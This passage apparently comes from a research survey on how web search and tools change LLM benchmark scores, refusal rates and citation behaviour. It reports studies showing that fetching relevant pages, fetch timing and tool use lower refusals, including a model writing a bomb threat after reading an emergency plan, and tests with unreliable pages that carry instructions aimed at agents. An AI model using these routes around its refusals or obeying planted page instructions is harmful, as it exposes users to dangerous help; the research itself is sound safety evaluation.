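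Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores on the HLE questions by up to 4%. That matches the gap between the agent's 24.8% on all 149 questions and its 20.8% on those with no leakage. But most of the questions they excluded had only metadata leakage, and their own results show that this is a poor sign of an unfair advantage. The agent found explicit answers to three of the 149 questions. If it would have missed all three without those answers, the leaks added two points. The other two points may be because the excluded questions were easier.

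MedMCQA, an Indian entrance exam widely copied online, is the worst case for leaked answers. The agent found explicit answers to about a quarter of the questions, and it got about 95% of those right, compared with 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, leaks added about 2.5 of the nearly 15 points that search added to the overall score. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points, although the agent found explicit answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. Leaks therefore can't explain most of the gain on either test, unless the detector missed a great many leaks.

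An agent can often find the answers online without raising its score much. On 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and the answer 60 times. Its accuracy was 97% without search and 99% with it, so finding answers could hardly have inflated its score. Readers still can't tell from the 99% whether the agent could research a new case.

### Searching or checking a guess

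Even when no answer key is online, an agent's score can overstate how much search helped, because the agent may already have a likely answer and use the web to check it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests for this, starting from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long, persistent browsing.

The researchers first tested the models without tools. They counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, which is a lenient standard. Working from memory, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp and Kimi K2.6 solved 62.0% of the Chinese version.

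They then restored the search tools but removed the documents that support each answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which replaces the live web with a fixed library and marks those documents. Agents could search as usual but could find only irrelevant or misleading pages. The average score for six models fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they answered from memory. MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%.

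The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes this as search pulling agents away from the right answer. That is a fair account of the scores, but the test doesn't show that all of this behavior is a fault. Many people would want an agent to withhold a guess it could not support after a long search, and such an agent would score zero here. The library also still contained documents chosen because they resemble the right evidence, so the agents faced more decoys than they would in an ordinary failed search.

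Transcripts provide more direct evidence of how agents search. More than half of the agents' queries rested on an idea that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. Forming a hypothesis and then testing it is a reasonable way to search, but the models made poor use of the evidence they found. When a search turned up supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

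The new benchmark has 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The writers chose obscure events, such as software flaws, minor sports results and earthquakes, over famous ones. They dropped questions that any of three testers could solve within 30 minutes. Without tools, all 11 models scored below 2%. The next table gives average accuracy with tools, over four attempts, for seven of them.

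| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | −35.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | −28.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | −27.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | −27.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | −23.1 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | −32.4 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | −13.8 points |

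The paper describes the fall as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its results range from 14 to 36. It argues that the new questions are not simply harder, because a separate group of people solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's, in similar times. This check is useful because harder questions could also lower scores.

GPT-5.4's rise from under 2% to 43% means it found at least 41 points' worth of answers it didn't already have. These results don't support the idea that agents merely verify answers they already know. BrowseComp scores are much higher because they mix the ability to find answers with memory. The 43% score is the better guide for someone who wants a model to research obscure recent events. For older and better-known subjects, memory is useful too, so BrowseComp may be a fair guide.

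The advantage of using recent facts shrinks as newer models are trained on later data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives their knowledge cutoff as June 2026, a month after LiveBrowseComp appeared. Those models may have learned some of its answers in training, so an evaluator would have to repeat the run without tools before assuming that they can't answer from memory.

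### One benchmark with and without tools

Developers now often report scores on the same benchmark with and without tools. A page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. On 2,500 questions, this 7.9-point gap is far too large to be sampling noise, and it means the model made about 18% fewer errors with tools.

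The gap measures the combined effect of search and the other tools. The model could also fetch pages, run code and call tools from within programs. It could condense its notes every 50,000 tokens and keep working up to a total of three million. Any of these might have helped with a hard calculation. Anthropic would have needed a third run, with everything except web access, to isolate the effect of search.

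Tools other than search can also change scores greatly. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Fable 5 passed 29.8% of the tasks in GDP.pdf, a test built on real PDF documents, but 72.7% with an internal scaffold and 87.6% with Python tools. These results are weak evidence about HLE because GDP.pdf rewards file-handling code more than web search. They do show why "with tools" is too vague a label.

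To limit contamination, Anthropic also blocked sites known to discuss HLE and had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs of a copied answer. Confirmed cases counted as wrong. These steps make it less likely that copying explains the 7.9 points, though Opus 4.6 may have missed some leaks and the blocklist covers only known sites. They also don't show whether the tested model used search to find an answer or to check a guess.

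Subtracting scores from different test runs can also mislead. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* relays a figure of 59.0% for the next models on HLE without tools. In an outside test described in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 53%, with 9% of the questions refused. If those refusals counted as wrong, the model got about 58% of the remaining questions right, which would explain most of the difference. The six-point gap between the two runs is nearly as large as Mythos Preview's gain from tools, so someone comparing a company's score with tools to an outsider's score without them could mistake the effect of refusals for a benefit of search.

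### Why live search is hard to repeat

For a typed question without tools, an evaluator can usually save everything the model received. With live search, the condition c in the notation used earlier contains much more:

c = (search provider, date, location, blocked sites, search budget, other settings)

The date of a test matters most for news questions, but it also affects old ones, because copies of a benchmark spread as people discuss it. A benchmark with no answer key online in January may have several by June. Suzgun and colleagues ran all six chatbots in parallel each day so that they at least searched the same web. Nobody can rerun that comparison with a newer model, because the news articles are no longer hours old.

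The choice of provider can change which leaked answers an agent finds. Gemini visited pages with the answers to 60% of the MedQA questions that Wang and colleagues tried. Step Deep Research did so for 9%, perhaps because its search engine favours Chinese sites. Valyu, which appears to search selected sources such as the medical index PubMed, did so for none. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in PubMed, Valyu's rate was 78%. A good medical researcher would also find the original article, so on this benchmark it is hard to distinguish research from contamination.

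Publishers block some AI providers but not others. The BBC restricts automated access and has threatened legal action against AI companies that ignore its restrictions. According to Stanford HAI, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. A company that respects the restrictions is therefore at a disadvantage on questions written from BBC articles. If the BBC changed its policy or signed a licence, scores could change even if the models stayed the same.

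The amount of searching is also a setting, and two evaluators who both write "with web search" may have allowed very different amounts. *LiveBrowseComp* allowed each agent 250 steps and 256,000 tokens, with up to ten results per search, and used none of the note-condensing that many products rely on. This kept the comparison fair but probably lowered some scores. Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released* reports that a group of Anthropic's agents working together reached 93.3% on BrowseComp, more than any single agent in the same tests.

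Saving the queries and pages from a run lets others check it for leaks later, but they can't use them to test a new model under the same conditions, because the new model will write different queries that lead to pages nobody saved.

### Fixed collections and blocklists

A fixed document collection solves that problem. Every model searches the same documents with the same search engine, whenever it is tested, and a researcher can remove the evidence to see the effect, as in the blocking test. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated collections for this reason. For a product such as the UN computing centre's World Bank system, a closed collection also resembles real use.

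For a product that searches the open web, the collection doesn't test much of what the customer is buying, including how well the provider's search engine ranks pages and whether it can reach last night's news. Building a collection is also laborious, since someone has to find the supporting documents for every question and add enough others to make the search realistically hard.

A blocklist takes much less work and still lets the model search the live web. Anthropic includes its HLE blocklist in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so other evaluators can use it. But evaluators have to keep updating the list as copies of the benchmark appear on forums and exam-preparation sites. Blocking a whole site such as GitHub would also remove much legitimate reference material, which could make search look less useful than it is.

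Marking copied answers as wrong, as Anthropic did, can overcorrect, because the model might have known the answer anyway. Applying this rule to Tongyi's MedMCQA results would lower its score with search from about 87% to 64%, well below the 72.5% it got with search off. The rule does little harm when leaks are rare, but the evaluator needs a different benchmark when they affect a quarter of the questions.

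Hidden questions have no published answer key to find, but testing a commercial model means sending them to its provider. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a private test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms required data retention. An agent with web search may also expose a hidden question by typing much of it into an outside search engine.

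## Whether web search lowers refusals

Turning on web search can change both how accurately a model answers and which requests it declines. The model may refuse less often because a retrieved page supplies harmful details it didn't know, or leads it to use details it did. Search can also raise refusals. A model told to answer only from retrieved documents may decline when they lack the answer, and a disturbing passage in the results may lead it to decline a harmless question. The difference between refusal rates with search on and off is the net result of these effects.

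### Five models with Wikipedia and the web

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered the same requests alone, as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and as an agent that could search the open web. The requests for harmful help came from XSTest and SafeArena, while BBQ and a section of AIR-Bench tested for social bias. A judge model scored the answers.

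Llama 3.2, the only model whose answer quality the team measured, gave better answers with retrieval. Its average score on a five-point scale rose from 2.15 to 2.95 on Wikipedia questions and from 3.30 to as much as 3.68 on web questions. Refusals fell in all 20 model-benchmark pairs. The table gives some of the refusal rates, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and benchmark | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web search |
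|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, XSTest | 96% ± 3 | 68% ± 9 | 55% ± 9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, XSTest | 98% ± 2 | 86% ± 5 | 88% ± 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, XSTest | 96% ± 3 | 85% ± 6 | 89% ± 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SafeArena | 88% ± 6 | 63% ± 8 | 61% ± 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SafeArena | 75% ± 8 | 68% ± 9 | 57% ± 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BBQ | 80% ± 5 | 50% ± 7 | 46% ± 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AIR-Bench | 65% ± 6 | 56% ± 6 | 58% ± 6 |

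Adding Wikipedia changed refusal rates much more than going from Wikipedia to the whole web. With the same agent software, models refused less often with the web than with Wikipedia in 12 of the 20 pairings, more often in seven and equally often in one.

Yu and colleagues treat fewer refusals on the bias tests as a loss of safety, but this is doubtful for some questions. They cut BBQ's scenarios down to short questions, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. A model can answer that question by looking up employment statistics, which may be better than declining.

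The paper also says that agents built on safety-trained models often behaved less safely than versions of those models with their refusals removed. In the main comparison, that conclusion rests mostly on the bias tests, because no agent refused less often on XSTest or SafeArena than the stripped version of the same model. A separate Llama agent, which searched Wikipedia by meaning instead of keywords, did refuse less often than the stripped model, at 68% versus 78% of XSTest requests and 36% versus 54% of SafeArena requests.

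Refusals fell less in larger models. The gap between the bare model and the Wikipedia agent shrank from 58 points with the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma to 21 with the 27-billion-parameter version on SafeArena, and from 31 to 6 on XSTest. The team also tested OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent, which refused 79% of the XSTest requests, compared with 97% for the baseline model. Operator can do much more than search, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of search alone.

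### The agent's instructions

The agents had both a search tool and new instructions to search, fetch pages and summarise what they found. Yu and colleagues think this emphasis on completing a task probably explains the drop in refusals. Their experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because no model received the agent's instructions without the search tool.

The study also shows that instructions can change refusal rates a great deal. Adding safety reminders without changing retrieval raised the refusal rate of the Llama agent with Wikipedia on XSTest from 86% to 97%, almost the same as the bare model's. The same reminders lowered the GPT-4o-mini agent's rate from 85% to 76%. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biological research prompts, changing only how the prompt framed the request moved Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate by 5.6 points and Amazon Nova Pro's by 86.7. An effect that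 large could easily hide an effect of search or be mistaken for one.

As in the speech tests, fewer refusals did not always mean more harm. With web search, Llama's refusal rate on XSTest fell by 10 points, but its average safety score only fell from 4.96 to 4.88 out of 5. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an agent explicitly refused only 8.7% of harmful requests but gave successful harmful help on just 1.3%. Some models did become more harmful with web search. Qwen's safety score on SafeArena, for example, fell from 4.82 to 3.75.

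### Fixing the page in advance

When an agent searches freely, its query, the page it opens and how it uses that page all vary together. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated some of these factors in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* by choosing the page themselves. Their framework, AgentREVEAL, pairs 320 harmful requests from HarmBench with 1,405 real web pages, saved so that every model read the same text. They tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on these requests in four conditions.

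| Condition | What happens | Mean harm (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The model gets the harmful request and no page | 1.80 |
| Inline | The prompt contains the page's text and the request | 2.47 |
| DEFER | The model fetches the page after a harmless first message, then gets the harmful request | 2.44 |
| Agent | The model gets the request and the page's address together, fetches the page and answers | 2.66 |

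On the harm scale, 1 is a full refusal, 2 is a partial refusal or a general, harmless reply, 3 is engaging with the request without giving anything plainly harmful, 4 is partial compliance and 5 is full compliance. GPT-4o graded the answers. Two people then regraded 400 of them without knowing which model or condition had produced each one. Agreement between one of them and GPT-4o was 0.74, and agreement between the two people was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro regraded about 800 answers and agreed with GPT-4o 92.1% of the time on whether an answer scored at least 3. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing averages, though single scores are less certain.

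The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. This is easier to interpret than the 47.8% increase the paper reports for the rise from 1.80 to 2.66, because percentage changes mean little on a scale that starts at 1. Measured from the lowest possible score, the same rise is from 0.80 to 1.66, an increase of more than 100%.

The true rise may be smaller than 0.86. For all four Qwen models, the difference between the published averages falls outside the study's confidence interval, and the paper doesn't explain why. The midpoints of the eight intervals average about 0.64. But all eight intervals exclude zero, so retrieval did make these models more harmful.

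GPT-4 had also rated each page's stance, from opposing the request to fully providing what was requested. The next table gives the average harm in the Agent condition for each stance.

| Page the model fetched | Mean harm |
|---|---|
| None (Control) | 1.80 |
| Opposes the request, for example with warnings | 2.25 |
| Discusses the subject without providing what the request asks for | 2.73 |
| Provides part of it | 2.71 |
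| Provides most of it | 2.71 |
| Provides all of it | 2.91 |
| Off-topic | 1.72 |

On average, the models gave more harmful answers after reading a page that argued against the harmful act than they did with no page. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, then wrote one after reading an emergency plan for people who receive such threats. The effect was statistically reliable in five of the eight models, and Gemma 3 12B's average fell slightly. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.70 in the four Qwen models and 0.20 in the other four. As with the overall result, the confidence intervals suggest a smaller average effect, about 0.26 instead of 0.45.

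### Adding up the effects

Nawal and colleagues summarise their results for relevant pages in a formula:

ΔH = α + βB + γs

ΔH is the rise in mean harm over the Control condition. The first term, α, is the effect of having any relevant page, even one that opposes the request. B is 1 if the model fetches the page in response to the harmful request and 0 otherwise, so β is the extra harm from fetching at that moment. s is the page's stance, from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for a page that provides everything, and γ is the difference in harm between the two.

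The table of conditions gives a β of 0.22 (2.66 − 2.44), and the stance table gives a γ of 0.66 (2.91 − 2.25). The paper doesn't report α, but an opposing page in the Agent condition raised harm by 0.45. If β is the same for opposing pages as for the average page, α is about 0.23 (0.45 − 0.22).

The formula fits the extremes better than the middle. For a page that discusses the subject without providing what the request asks for, s is 0.25, so the formula predicts a mean harm of about 2.42, but the measured value was 2.73. Most of the rise in harm comes between pages that oppose a request and pages that only discuss it, and more useful pages add little. The terms also interact, as β fell from 0.22 to 0.12 when the pages were off-topic.

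### Two proposed causes

The first proposed cause is topical activation, in which a page about a harmful subject makes the model more likely to use what it already knows about it. Nawal and colleagues looked for signs of this in two Qwen models, using answers that had become more harmful after an opposing page. The pages scored about 2 on the harm scale, and the answers scored above 4. Close to 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page, so the models were not copying from it.

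They then estimated how likely each model was to begin its answer with a refusal, based on a list of typical opening words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability was 83% without a page and 18% with an opposing page. When GPT-4o replaced the page's words about the harmful subject with neutral ones but kept its warnings, the probability rose to 65%. With an unrelated page of the same length, it was 77%. Qwen2.5-14B followed the same pattern. These results favour topical activation over the idea that any retrieved text weakens refusals, but they cover only one model family and 50 requests per model. The researchers had picked those requests because the opposing page made the answers to them more harmful.

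The second proposed cause is that the model fetches the page before deciding whether to refuse and, having already acted on the harmful request, is more likely to complete it. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias. The main evidence is the gap between the Agent and DEFER conditions, which use the same tool, tool instructions and page but differ in when the model fetches the page. Seven of the eight models were more harmful in the Agent condition than in DEFER.

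DEFER spreads the exchange over two messages, which might help by giving the model a second chance to refuse. To check this, the researchers put a harmless exchange before the ordinary Agent request. Across six models, this lowered harm by 0.10, compared with 0.29 for DEFER on the same requests. They also placed more small talk between the page and the harmful request to test whether the page's influence faded with distance, but a second extra exchange made almost no difference. To check whether the formatting of the tool's output mattered, they pasted the page into the prompt with the same formatting but without fetching it. Harm was still higher with a real fetch in eight of nine models, though two of the nine differences were too small to be reliable.

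DEFER did not make the models less useful, and it raised their average accuracy on trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%, perhaps because they had finished fetching before they had to answer. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) also found that timing matters. Models trained to search refused about as well as before in ordinary use, but searching before they had a chance to refuse did more damage than searching afterwards.

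### Whether the page's content matters

Yu and colleagues conclude that safety falls largely regardless of what the model retrieves, while Nawal and colleagues find that the drop depends on the page being relevant. Much of this disagreement arises because the two teams varied different things.

Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 either one Wikipedia document or up to ten at each of four search steps. Most of the drop in refusals came with the first document. They then improved the search queries, which raised the share of useful documents found on a separate fact-checking test from 16.8% to 49.7% without making the model less safe. So neither retrieving more documents nor searching more accurately had much effect, but the team never gave the model deliberately off-topic pages. Even a poor search for a harmful request is likely to return something on the subject, and in AgentREVEAL on-topic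 material was enough to raise harm.

The off-topic pages in AgentREVEAL's main test covered other risky subjects, including ATM malware and making MDMA. They did not increase harm, which suggests that a page must match the request to do so, not just cover a dangerous subject. But the prompt required the model to base its answer on the page, so a model given an irrelevant page could have declined only because the page was no help.

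One of AgentREVEAL's smaller tests makes that explanation less likely. Six models fetched an encyclopedia article about bicycles and then received the harmful request with no mention of the article. Their mean harm was 1.74, close to the 1.80 that the same models averaged with no page. Harm did not rise even though the models had been instructed to use a tool and had just used it. The instructions in the study by Yu and colleagues were worded differently, however, so this test does not rule out that they had an effect there.

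*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested the effect of document relevance more directly, using 346 harmful questions whose answers appear on Wikipedia. Five open models were given the questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the subject that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly, which measures how much usable information it gave away.

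| Model | No documents | Answer included | On-topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three judge models separately decided whether each response was harmful, and a response was flagged if at least two said it was. Every model was most harmful when the documents included the answer and least harmful with random documents. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were no more harmful than with no documents, Phi-4 was slightly more harmful, and only Qwen was clearly more harmful. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, so much of the extra harm came from answers that did not match the reference.

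This supports AgentREVEAL's finding that content matters, but not its suggestion that a relevant page is usually enough. Four of AgentREVEAL's eight models were from the Qwen2.5 family, which may have made topical activation look more general than it is. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also wrote factual questions, whereas HarmBench includes requests to write things such as threats and false articles. A model can write a threat without finding a particular fact, so a page on the subject may help more with that kind of request.

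Random documents did not necessarily strengthen the models' safeguards. Another judge sorted refusals by their stated reason, and the number that cited missing information grew as the documents became less relevant. For example, when Phi-4 had no documents, it refused on safety grounds to answer a question about causing fatal car accidents. When given random documents about gardening, it said only that they did not cover the subject. Both answers are harmless, but the second gives little reason to expect that the model would still refuse if it had a relevant document.

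Evaluators therefore need to say what they count as a refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only answers that decline because the request is harmful or disallowed, so a model that says it lacks the right tool is not counted as refusing. The paper acknowledges that its rates for some models may depend on this definition. The evaluation of the UN computing centre's system did count answers that declined for lack of documents, because the operator wanted the system to decline in those cases.

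### Stronger models

Nawal and colleagues repeated parts of their experiment on six commercial models. The table gives the rise in mean harm from an opposing page, and the extra harm from fetching in response to the harmful request instead of beforehand.

| Model | Opposing page | Fetching on the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 3.7) | +0.07 | +0.26 |
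| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |

GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude refused nearly everything with or without an opposing page, which moved the average score by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. DeepSeek-V3 was more harmful when it fetched the page before answering, so separating fetching from answering would have made it less safe.

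The first column also leaves out requests for copyrighted text. On those requests, an opposing page made four of the six models much safer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's harm score fell by 3.38 points. Nawal and colleagues exclude them because the pages discussed copyright enforcement rather than the requested work. This is reasonable, but their averages for open models include copyright requests. Including them here would probably have made the average negative for at least three of the commercial models.

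A model may also decline before it retrieves anything. When Nawal and colleagues let models decide whether to fetch a page for a harmful request, Qwen2.5-3B fetched one 85.1% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7% and o4-mini 1.4%. AgentREVEAL's main test supplies the page's address and tells the model to open it, so it measures how a model behaves after opening the page, which o4-mini would seldom do in ordinary use.

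Products may also add filters such as Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harm. It cut the share of answers scoring 3 or more from 46.4% to 5.1% in the Agent condition and from 24.6% to 3.6% with no page. This removed most of the gap between the two conditions, but the filter's false-positive rate was 21–25% with retrieval, compared with 7–9% without it.

The closest test on 2026's leading models used image tools and code instead of web search. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that came with a picture. In one condition, the models could crop the picture, label its contents, read its text or run code on it. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each of four models failed to refuse, averaged over three benchmarks.

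| Model | No tools | Tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% | +2.3 ± 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% | +4.5 ± 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | +4.7 ± 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% | +4.3 ± 1.0 |

These effects are much smaller than most of those Yu and colleagues found, but well outside the margin of error. All 11 models got worse, by 2 to 13 points.

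Takehi and colleagues also tested the effect of instructions, which the study of search agents did not. They gave five commercial models either minimal or more structured instructions, each with and without tools. The more structured instructions changed the failure rate by half a point or less, while the tools raised it by about four points with either type of instructions.

In another check, the cropping tool secretly returned the original picture instead of a crop. Models failed to refuse 34.2% of the time with the fake tool and 34.0% with the real one. The tool therefore didn't have to provide new information to lower refusals, which fits the idea that acting on a request makes refusal less likely. This doesn't contradict AgentREVEAL's finding on relevance, because the returned picture was still about the harmful request. It is uncertain whether web search has the same effect on these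 models, since search can bring in instructions and facts that a cropped picture cannot.

### When retrieval causes over-refusal

Retrieved text can also make a model decline a harmless question. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) paired harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, some of which contained harmful instructions. For example, a harmless question about assessing chest pain might come with two ordinary medical passages and one about forging a medical certificate.

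Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama seldom refused when every passage was harmless, but refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew. It was most likely to refuse questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law. The same kind of passage that might lead one model to comply with harmful requests can therefore lead another to refuse harmless ones.

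The 53.4% is not an estimate for ordinary web search, because Maskey and colleagues put harmful passages in most of their sets, and some sets contained nothing else. They also told the models to use only the passages provided, so some refusals may reflect missing information rather than excessive caution. Yu and colleagues tested 250 harmless requests with ordinary web search and found no significant change in Llama 3.2's safety score, but they did not report how many of those requests the model refused.

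### Repeating an unreliable page

A search agent can also cause harm when answering a harmless query if it relies on an unreliable page. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo et al., 2025) tested agents on 300 harmless queries, adding one unreliable website to the genuine search results. The websites contained misinformation, biased claims, hidden advertising, harmful advice or instructions aimed at the agent. A judge model checked whether the agent's answer passed the problem on to the user.

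| Model | Search results supplied automatically | Agent decides when to search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1% | 58.5% |
| o4-mini | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% |

These figures are shares of unsafe answers to harmless questions, not failures to refuse. The model should answer such questions without relying on the bad page. A model could be good at refusing harmful requests and poor at spotting unreliable pages, or the reverse, so an evaluator who reports only the refusal rate with search on has not tested for this risk.

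These rates apply only when a bad page is in the results, and the way the test cases were selected raised them. Dong and colleagues kept a case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave an unsafe answer with the bad page and a safe one without it. To see how common bad pages are in practice, they collected 8,933 ordinary search results, and GPT-4.1 flagged 4.3% of them as probable content farms, sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. In a separate test of 1,000 yes-or-no health questions, adding Google search changed 46 of Qwen3-8B's answers, mostly towards accepting a risky treatment.

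How an agent searched greatly affected its rate of unsafe answers. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell to 57.4% when the agent broke up the question, searched repeatedly and reviewed its findings. Reminding agents that some websites might be unreliable did little, but having GPT-4.1-mini screen the results first roughly halved the unsafe answers. As a screener, GPT-4.1-mini caught 44.2% of the bad pages, but when answering questions it passed on the contents of such pages about nine times in ten.

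## How citations change what is answered and what is scored

Even when an evaluator treats citation separately from search, "with citations" can describe three different tests. The user's question may contain a citation, such as "according to a 2021 study", the prompt may include an instruction to give references, or the grader may credit a claim only if the cited source supports it. In the notation used earlier, the first two belong to the conditions c, and the third belongs to the marking rule r.

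### Citations in the question

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested whether attaching a citation to a claim changes how models respond to it. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 110,282 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim appears with a real citation, with a fabricated one and with none. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, was told whether each claim was true and marked each answer right or wrong.

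| Model | Wrong on true claims with a fabricated citation | Rise over no citation | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 points | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 points | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 points | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 points | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 points | More errors |
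| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 points | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 points | No clear change |

All seven models were less accurate on true claims when the claims came with a fabricated citation. Real citations also lowered accuracy for six of the seven, with the largest drop, 15.6 points, for GPT 5.4 mini. Most of that model's loss with fabricated citations therefore came from having any citation at all.

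With a citation added, Llama, GPT and Claude made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, which suggests that the citation made them more suspicious of any claim. Khurana and colleagues describe the effect of citations as models giving in to authority. That doesn't fit these three models' results, because the citation appears to back the claim, so a model that trusted it should accept more true claims. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 did worse on both true and false claims.

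The opposite effects partly cancel out in an average. Claude's errors rose by 15.0 points on true claims and fell by 6.5 on false ones, so a test with equal numbers of each would show a rise of only about 4 points. On a test with only false claims, fabricated citations would appear to make Claude more accurate.

Some of the errors on true claims may be reasonable objections to the source. Error rates were highest in general knowledge, where Llama and Claude each got about 77% of true claims wrong when the citation was fabricated. A model that says it can't find the study is correctly pointing out a fault in the question, but the judge gave each answer only one label and could have counted this as denying the fact. The six-chatbot news audit had a similar problem with a question that credited a real figure to the wrong group. Even the "real" citations for general knowledge came from unrelated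 papers in the other three fields, so a model could rightly object to those too.

Error rates also varied by 4 to 17 points between citation formats, depending on the model. Opening with "According to" and the source was among the two worst formats for five of the seven models. Giving only an author's name and a year had the lowest error rate for six. The journal's prestige made almost no difference.

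### Asking the model for references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models research questions with and without a request for references. The models gave no formal references in the 3,030 responses where none were requested. When asked for references, they produced 69,557, and the share that failed a check against three scholarly databases ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%, depending on the model.

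The zero depends partly on what Naser counted as a reference. For the unprompted answers, the software required at least two of three features: an author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or volume and page numbers. An answer that mentioned only "a 2019 study by Smith" would not have qualified. Still, an evaluator who never asks for references will find few to check, and could report no fabrication for a model that invents half its references when asked to provide them.

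The range of 11.4% to 56.8% depends even more on the scoring rule. Naser gave each reference a match score from 0 to 100:

match = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Any reference that scored below 80 was counted as hallucinated, but when Naser had a model with web search check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it classified 71 as genuine. The table shows how lowering the threshold to 65 changes the results for five of the models.

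| Model | References given | Unverified, threshold 80 | Unverified, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Across all ten models, the lower threshold cuts the unverified share from 42% to 17%. So most of the references Naser counted as hallucinated were probably real papers with mistakes in the title, authors or year. Only 6% of them had no detectable resemblance to any paper in the databases. A garbled reference still wastes a reader's time, but the reader can often find the paper.

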